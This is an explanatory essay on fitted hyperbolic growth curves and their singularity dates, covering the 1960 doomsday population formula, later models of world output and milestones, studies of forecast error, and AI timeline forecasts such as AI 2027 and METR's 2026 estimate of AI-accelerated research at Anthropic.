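Next, they assume that an innovation needs many separate requirements and arrives when the last one is met. Its date is then the latest of many random dates. Whatever the distribution of the individual dates, the latest of a large number usually follows one of three patterns, known as extreme-value distributions. A single formula covers all three:

F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

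Putting this into the equation for performance gives y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), which is the fitted curve. The sign of λ depends on how the dates of the requirements are spread. If very late dates are quite common, λ is positive and growth is slower than exponential. If late dates become rare quickly, as in a normal distribution, λ is zero and growth is exponential. If there is a last possible date, λ can be negative, and that date is the singularity.

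The curve in the worked example, y = 100/(2030−t), can arise from an innovation with ten requirements, each equally likely to be met at any time in the thousand years before 2030. The probability that all ten are met by 2020 is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and −1/log 0.904 is 9.95, close to the hyperbola's value of 10. For 1990, the same calculation gives 2.45, compared with 2.5 on the hyperbola.

No invention in this example makes the next one easier. The hyperbola comes entirely from the deadline in 2030, and the derivation gives no reason why the requirements for better computers should have a deadline. The derivation also assumes that these requirements are largely independent, whereas advances in chip design, materials and manufacturing clearly depend on one another. The example is a much less plausible account of computing history than feedback, but it shows that a good hyperbolic fit is not enough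 to establish that a feedback loop exists. Evidence for the loop has to come from studying how the research is done.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Most of the direct evidence is from 2026. The most detailed public study is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found a 1.9-fold speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

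The 95% interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only one way of analysing the scores. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the estimate may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

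According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that these models also rule out a single jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at the old rate, which the public models alone would allow.

Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing the research. For example, the industry-wide acceleration that Epoch AI found came from reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors were probably more important in late 2025.

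Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even their model's most aggressive forecast. However, the 80% is a guess, and much of the evidence behind it is secret.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

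The numbers are larger for measures of how much work AI does. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. More code doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also need good ideas and computing power for experiments.

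If the pace of research doubles, that is evidence that the loop is working, but it doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic. If AI did half the work almost instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast and stay at that pace unless AI took over more of the work. Once AI did all of it, further acceleration would depend on whether AI's efficiency grew faster than the difficulty of the research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

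Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the process, with people still involved. The companies' results may differ because AI is speeding up their research by different amounts, or because they measured progress differently. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic falls close to 1 under some methods.

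By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, was saying that AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in Gemini's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* also reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu's explanation is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the lab's own measurement was then less than two months old.

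Better AI could be necessary for technological progress without accelerating it. Naam argues that as research gets harder, companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. In Jones's equation, extra labour can be essential to progress while the growth rate stays the same, as happened with human researchers throughout the twentieth century.

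## What became of earlier singularity dates?

The best-known singularity date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. In 1960, three researchers fitted world population with a hyperbola that reaches infinity on that day. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, cites a United Nations figure of about 8.3 billion for the actual population. Still, the formula had stayed within about 11% of the true figure for more than thirty years.

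Several dates estimated from computing records and from METR's time horizons have also passed. Most of the dates that later researchers estimated from population, world output and lists of historical milestones fall between 2027 and 2106, so it is too early to check them.

### A population that cooperates

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the standard population equation, in which the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers this rate, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles quite well.

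The three researchers, who worked in an electrical engineering department, thought that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hazards, and might grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population N:

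dN/dt = a₀·N^(1+1/q)

This is the growth equation with r = 1 + 1/q. Kremer's model later gave an economic reason for it.

To test the idea, they collected estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and dropped those that seemed to copy one another, which left 24. Least squares gave

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent was 0.990 ± 0.009, so r is about 2.01 and the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The data typically differed from the curve by about 7%. On this curve, the population doubles in half the time left before the singularity date. The paper prints a factor of 0.445, but its equation gives 0.50. The next doubling would take about 33 years from 1960, but about five years from 2016.

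Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago and a single person, "Adam", some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Von Foerster and colleagues had more faith in extrapolating the curve forward. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These checks suggest that the trend had been stable for a thousand years, which is evidence in its favour, but they can't show that it would continue. Von Foerster and colleagues also found it reassuring that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, measured in years. But on the fitted curve, the population doubled about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in that additional 4%.

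### Why a Friday the 13th?

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, giving a range from May 2021 to May 2032. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reprints part of a news story from the journal *Science*, describes how von Foerster picked the day. According to The New York Times in 1960, he looked near the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice "a joke."

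The margin of error covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve. It assumes that population would keep following the curve, which was the doubtful assumption. Population is 8.3 billion and growing by about 1% a year, so it will not become infinite even by 2032, the late end of the margin.

Demographers were annoyed, and some pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. This is correct, and it's an early version of the argument about generation times, but the formula's doubling time drops below nine months only in the middle of 2025, when the formula gives a population of about 120 billion. The objection means that the curve had to fail eventually, but it would have been an extraordinarily good forecast if it had held until 2025.

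Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But the formula outperformed most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a news agency's summary of an article in The Independent. It also appeared in textbooks, at a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, and in a US Supreme Court case on abortion in 1971.

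### The formula against the actual population

The table shows the formula's mid-year values next to the United Nations' estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages over the preceding decade, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
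| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

In mid-October 2026, a month before the date, the formula gives about two trillion people, some 240 times the actual number.

For the first three decades, the formula underestimated the population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The two accounts agree because the curve crossed the actual population at about that time and then rose quickly above it.

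### Right level, wrong growth rate

The formula failed because it required the population growth rate to keep rising, and the rate had stopped rising long before 1993. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Open Philanthropy dates the peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and the rate has since fallen by half.

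This did not show in the population figures for 25 years because a population's size is the sum of all its past growth and responds slowly when the growth rate changes. A forecast whose growth rate is off by half a percentage point takes about twenty years to be off by 10%. The curve also had to close an existing gap. It was 7% below the actual population in 1960, and rapid population growth in the 1960s widened the gap to 11%. During the 1970s the two grew at the same average rate, as population growth slowed and the curve's growth sped up. After that the curve grew faster and the gap closed.

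The formula's population figures were most accurate around 1993, even though the growth rate it predicted for that time, 3.0%, was about twice the actual rate. Anyone who checked only the population level would have trusted the formula most just before it failed.

The reciprocal plot would have shown the departure from the fitted curve earlier. On that curve, 1/N (with N in billions) falls by about 0.053 every decade. The actual reciprocal fell by about 0.06 in the 1960s, but by only 0.04 in the 1980s and 0.02 in the 2000s. A straight line through the reciprocals for 1960 and 1970 reaches zero in about 2013. The date is about 2040 for a line through 1980 and 1990, and about 2100 for one through 2010 and 2020, so the projected singularity moved back by more years than had passed.

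Doubling times show the same change. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the population reached 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so each doubling took 48 years. On the curve, the population reaches those sizes in 1933, 1980 and 2003, so the second doubling should have taken half as long as the first.

People had started having fewer children. Hart reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in 1960 to 2.2 now, and yearly births from 32 per thousand people to 16. Prosperity no longer led to population growth in the way Kremer's model assumes.

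### Was it a forecast or a warning?

Cohen criticizes von Foerster because he "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." The equation does leave this out, but the paper's last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would require roughly halving the birth rate, or reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. The world has since done almost exactly that, mostly without the taxes and laws that the paper lists as possible means.

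Von Foerster doesn't seem to have expected an infinite population, and *Time* reported this when the paper appeared. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, remembers it as tongue-in-cheek (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to predict an adaptive system by extending its past, and that people should limit population growth before conditions on the planet did.

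Rocha was replying to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose commentary appeared in *Science* in October 2026. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, Birchenall treats the failed equation as a lesson in the dangers of "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The table supports this. The 1960s were a poor guide to the next sixty years because medicine and sanitation had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, and the population was growing even faster than the hyperbola required.

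The two readings are compatible, but Rocha's makes the paper sound more modest than it was. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they could predict doomsday "within approximately 10 years", and they defended their calculations when mathematicians and demographers attacked them in the journal's letters pages. They also thought that a control mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. They were joking about the infinite population but serious in claiming that growth would keep accelerating unless governments or families acted. On that reading, the forecast assumed that neither would act, and that assumption failed within a decade.

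### Later dates for population and output

Johansen and Sornette revisited the problem in 2001 with population data up to 1998, estimates of world output and long series of share prices. They concluded that population and output were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had already peaked around 1970, some eighty years before that date, and they took this as a sign that the change of regime they expected had begun.

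That interpretation is reasonable, but it means the date predicts little. Their date is also later partly because of the slowdown. A straight line through the reciprocals of the actual population in 1990 and 2000 reaches zero in about 2060, compared with 2013 for the line through 1960 and 1970. A hyperbola fitted to data that have begun to level off may still fit well but give a later singularity.

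Roodman used world output since 10,000 BCE instead of population, as a better measure of the capacity to innovate, and obtained a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. He had hoped that the random shocks in his model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but he reports in his essay for Open Philanthropy that it remained almost inevitable. In simulations starting in 2019, the probability that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

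Odds like that apply only to the equation, because no amount of economic data could justify them for the real world. The timing was much less certain than the outcome. When Roodman started the simulations in 10,000 BCE instead, the median date was 1527. One of twenty sample histories had exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had still not exploded by the year 5000.

The projected singularity date of 2047 is still two decades away, but it requires rapid growth well before then. The straight line Roodman draws through the historical data puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars. Output was $73.6 trillion in 2019, so it would have to grow by about 11% a year for eighteen years. Over the nineteen years before 2019 it only doubled, growing by less than 4% a year. The model had also overestimated growth since 1990.

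Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode, for example if it crosses environmental limits.

### One hyperbola or several growth modes?

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether history supports a hyperbola. Estimates of ancient populations are largely guesswork, and Garfinkel noted that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. Using figures up to 1700, he fitted an equation in which the growth rate depends on a power B of the population. An exponential has B = 0 and the simple hyperbola has B = 1. The interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out the simple hyperbola but not the exponential. Garfinkel added that with data this poor, the result is weak evidence either way.

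Garfinkel thought that a few separate growth modes were at least as plausible. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed in 2000 that history consists of three exponential growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each faster than the last. The modes might differ because nomads couldn't accumulate much equipment or livestock, and farming societies depended on plants for nearly all their energy. Garfinkel himself favoured a messier account, in which growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough maximum rate.

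Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Rejecting B = 1 rules out only one speed of acceleration, and any B above zero still gives accelerating growth and a singularity. Roodman's own estimate of B, for world output since 10,000 BCE, was about 0.55, or a q of about 1.8 in the notation of the general hyperbola.

The logic is right, and it corrects a common confusion between the simple hyperbola and hyperbolic growth in general. But it doesn't fully answer Garfinkel, because his interval for the years before 1700 also includes zero. Roodman's estimate covers the industrial era, when everyone agrees that growth was faster. Fitting one equation to a whole period of three successive exponentials would also produce a positive B, just as a single break in a computing record can produce a singularity date.

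The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the exchange, offered a simpler check. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. Starting from the 4 million people that Roodman assumes for 10,000 BCE, it would have passed 50 billion by the year 0. Growth must therefore have accelerated at some point between the invention of farming and the industrial revolution.

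But Christiano also showed that if the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, or about 400 million people in the year 0. That is high but no longer absurd. Whether farming societies grew exponentially or faster therefore depends on ancient population figures that could easily be wrong by half.

Roodman also complained that most of this debate lacked an explicit model of the errors. Without one, any curve can fit any history, because the errors can be whatever they need to be. If an S-curve levels off in 1950, for instance, the population will be above it at every later date, and such a run of errors on one side shows that the curve is wrong. His own model had the same problem, because its errors also came in runs, and he conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

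Hanson extrapolated from past growth modes and suggested that the next one might double output every few days or weeks. If another mode followed on the same pattern, it could arrive within days. A model with separate growth modes can therefore also point to something like a singularity, although it has only two or three past transitions to extrapolate from.

### Dates from lists of milestones

Another group of researchers fitted hyperbolas to the timing of major events. Kurzweil's 2005 book charts the shrinking gaps between milestones, which he described as exponential progress. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed one of the lists behind those charts. Theodore Modis had compiled it, and it runs from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years to the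 next milestone, a method that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had used in 2003. The best fit was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year. The formula gives about one per thousand years in the year 29 and one per century in 1829. It fits the data with an R² of 0.999, and Korotayev shows that an exponential fits much worse. Panov's own list, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution, gives a singularity date of 2027. Von Foerster's date was almost the same, and Korotayev sees the agreement as evidence of a regularity that spans billions of years of evolution.

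A list of milestones can follow a hyperbola simply because people know more about recent events and divide them more finely. Suppose someone in 2000 lists four events, from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years earlier. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, always 90% of the age of the earlier event. If t is the year of the earlier event, the rate is 1.11/(2000 − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2000, the year the list was made. A similar list made in 1500 would have given a singularity in 1500.

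This effect can't explain the whole of Korotayev's result, since 2029 is a quarter of a century after Modis and Panov compiled their lists. But the exact date depends on very few entries. In the fitted formula, each milestone falls about halfway between the previous one and the singularity, so moving or adding a single recent event could shift the date by decades while hardly changing the R². The match between the two lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Modis and Panov chose from the same history at about the same time.

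Korotayev reads 2029 as a turning point after which change will gradually slow down, not as the date when technology explodes. A gradual slowdown would be less obvious than an explosion and could take decades to confirm, especially when the measure depends on which future events count as milestones.

A later study he co-wrote shows how much the choice of milestones matters. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020), in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*, applied the same equation to changes in technology since 40,000 BCE. The fit was again very close (R² = 0.99), but the paper's highlights give 2106 as a possible date. The abstract puts the singularity in the early 21st century, probably a slip for the 22nd, where the period in the title ends. The researchers expect technology to speed up after the 2030s, partly because ageing societies will need it, and to slow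 down towards the end of the century as ageing begins to hold it back.

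## How far ahead can a fitted trend be trusted?

For a technology that improves at a steady rate, a fitted exponential gives useful forecasts a decade or more ahead, although the error grows over time. Accelerating curves are much less reliable, because a difference in acceleration too small to detect in past data can move a predicted date by decades. Researchers have tested exponential forecasts on dozens of technologies, but they do not appear to have tested hyperbolic forecasts on that scale.

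### Tests on 62 technologies

An out-of-sample test fits a curve using only data from before a chosen past date, then compares the curve's forecast with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) applies this test to 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, and repeats it from many starting dates. It uses 10 to 39 years of inflation-adjusted unit costs for each technology.

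"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six proposed laws. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936 for aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law relates cost to yearly production instead, because large factories make each unit more cheaply. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws proposed by Nordhaus, and a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws.

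Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's combination fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The combination of Wright and Goddard also did worse in long-range forecasts, probably because of its extra parameter. These results are direct evidence that a model can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. The same problem may affect a hyperbola, which has one more parameter than an exponential.

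Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. If production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every five years, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested the two laws and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If two forecasts depend on the same steady growth, their agreement is therefore weak support for either.

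Forecast errors grew faster than in proportion to the number of years ahead. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rose by about 0.025 with each additional year. For household solar electricity, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, a factor of two in either direction. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, a factor of about five.

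### A random walk with drift

Those forecasts treated each year's deviation from the trend line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that every shock lasts. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, a trend line implies that the price will soon return to its old path. In a random walk with drift, next year's change starts from the higher price:

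y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, the drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, take the latest cost and add τ times the estimated drift. If the estimate of the drift uses the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the drift is known exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two are equal when τ = m, so once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, error in the estimated drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

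Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with distance much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this correlation between years made the formula fit the data. They chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, so the size of the errors is a weaker test of the model than the way they grew.

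The next table applies the corrected formula to a technology as volatile as solar modules, where K is 0.15. Each entry is the factor by which a forecast typically misses (one standard deviation).

| Years ahead | With 6 years of data | With 34 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of 7.4 over twenty years. When a twenty-year forecast is based on six years of data, its typical error is almost as large as the expected improvement. With 34 years of data, the error is less than half as large.

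Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules using data up to 2013, when modules cost $0.82 per watt. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least that much in 2030. Their central forecast for 2019 works out at about $0.45 per watt, and the actual price was about $0.38, well within the expected error.

Two features of the study probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose full records showed no significant improvement, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. Progress was also slightly slower than predicted in the longest forecasts, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

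Fast-improving technologies were harder to predict. The yearly shock was 0.15 for solar modules, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. A typical shock therefore changed the cost of sequencing by a factor of 2.3 in one year.

### The missing test of hyperbolas

Neither study included a hyperbola. Both mention the evidence for superexponential progress in computing, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may hold only over periods of 50 years or less. Most of their records were far too short to show such a gradual departure from exponential growth. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends and found that growth curves and time-series methods remained popular. They also note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as best.

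The closest evidence available comes from individual cases. The 1960 population formula, Roodman's model of world output and the hyperbolas fitted to METR's time horizons in 2025 all eventually overshot, as any hyperbola must before its singularity date. A fairer test would compare many hyperbolas with exponentials several doublings before that date, when a hyperbola could be the more accurate of the two. In February 2026, one of the time-horizon hyperbolas was still more accurate than the exponential.

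### Acceleration in the AI 2027 model

AI forecasters have had no such test when deciding how much acceleration to assume. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, along with a model of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough.

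AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains how the trend could steepen. With 45% probability, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If d is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one and the first doubling takes t₁, then infinitely many doublings take

t₁/(1 − d)

If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, the fitted curve reaches infinity in a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − d. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, that time is 45 months. The curve is a general hyperbola, proportional to 1/(time remaining)^q, where q = ln 2/ln(1/d). When d is ½, q is 1, which gives the simple hyperbola. When d is 0.9, q is about 6.6 and the feedback exponent r, the power of the current level to which its rate of increase is proportional, is only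 1.15.

Even such weak acceleration matters when the target is many doublings away. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that horizon takes just over 16 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | d | Time to 2 hours | Time to ten working years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
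| 5% longer | 1.05 | 14.2 months | 9.1 years | never |
| the same time | 1 | 13.5 months | 6.1 years | never |
| 5% less time | 0.95 | 12.8 months | 4.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% less time | 0.9 | 12.2 months | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |

The fastest and slowest curves are only two months apart after three doublings, but six years apart by the target. An analyst with data on the first three doublings could hardly tell which curve was right, because ordinary errors in the measured horizons are larger than the differences between the curves.

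The AI Futures Project has two main arguments for setting d below 1. The first concerns AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon measures tasks by how long people need to do them. If a finite amount of progress can produce such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This does not establish when the acceleration starts, and the group concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though it thinks this unlikely.

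The other argument is that later doublings should be easier because of the skills they require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same planning and error correction. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, estimated this effect without first checking what his numbers implied. He got a d of about 0.93 by comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and 0.7 by comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years. If both are right, no single value of d describes the whole curve.

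### What titotal found

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that the singularity date does not depend on the starting horizon. The formula t₁/(1 − d) contains only the first doubling time and d, so a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds gives the same date as one of 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it also means the date depends almost entirely on the current growth rate and an assumed value of d.

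titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the modellers had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug and paid titotal $500. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few smaller ones, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

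titotal's broader objection was that the data allow too many curves. Two accelerating curves, each with three fitted constants, matched METR's data almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed. It defended publishing a model anyway, on the grounds that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone choosing whether to go to law school, for example, makes an implicit forecast either way. This justifies making a forecast, but a precise date can still give false confidence if the reader doesn't also see how far it moves under other assumptions.

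### Looking for a better anchor

The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. It keeps the factor d, with a median of 0.92, but applies it to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. If AI also speeds up research, effective compute grows faster, so the horizon can accelerate for two separate reasons.

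The result is still extremely sensitive to d. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing d alone could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out the time horizon. It assumes that AI automates a growing fraction f of research tasks but never all of them, and that human work on the rest limits the pace of research. Research labour then becomes 1/(1−f) times as productive, or 100 times when f is 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

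A forecast of very rapid progress therefore doesn't require a superexponential time horizon. Modelling how AI automates research avoids choosing a curve by eye, but it requires estimates of how quickly automation spreads. Kwa thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as an anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. Lifland and colleagues added two other anchors, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers).

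The simple uplift model assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. On those estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

The current uplift is very uncertain. A METR study gave a range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. Changing the model's uplift from 2 to 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and changing it to 4 moves the date to September 2027. The gain from AI differs 15-fold between these two cases (0.2 versus 3), but the dates are only 20 months apart, far less than the choice of d can move them. The assumed doubling time matters more, and it comes mostly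 from employees' own reports.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the anchors feed into the same larger model, and the same people chose their parameters, so the anchors could easily err in the same direction, as Wright's and Moore's laws did. The three forecasters' overall medians for full automation of coding still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

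In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among Lifland and colleagues, gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic changed the group's minds. In their November update, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

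Extending recent trends as straight lines or exponentials gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also calculated a median of February 2027 using only the simulated histories in their model that matched the new estimate. That date deserves less weight than the others because the model had treated those histories as very unlikely. If the model was wrong about 2026, its unlikely histories may also be wrong about 2027. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

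### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts start from time horizons that are too long. Naam compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how well AI performs their own research work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google. Horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as the measured ones, respectively.

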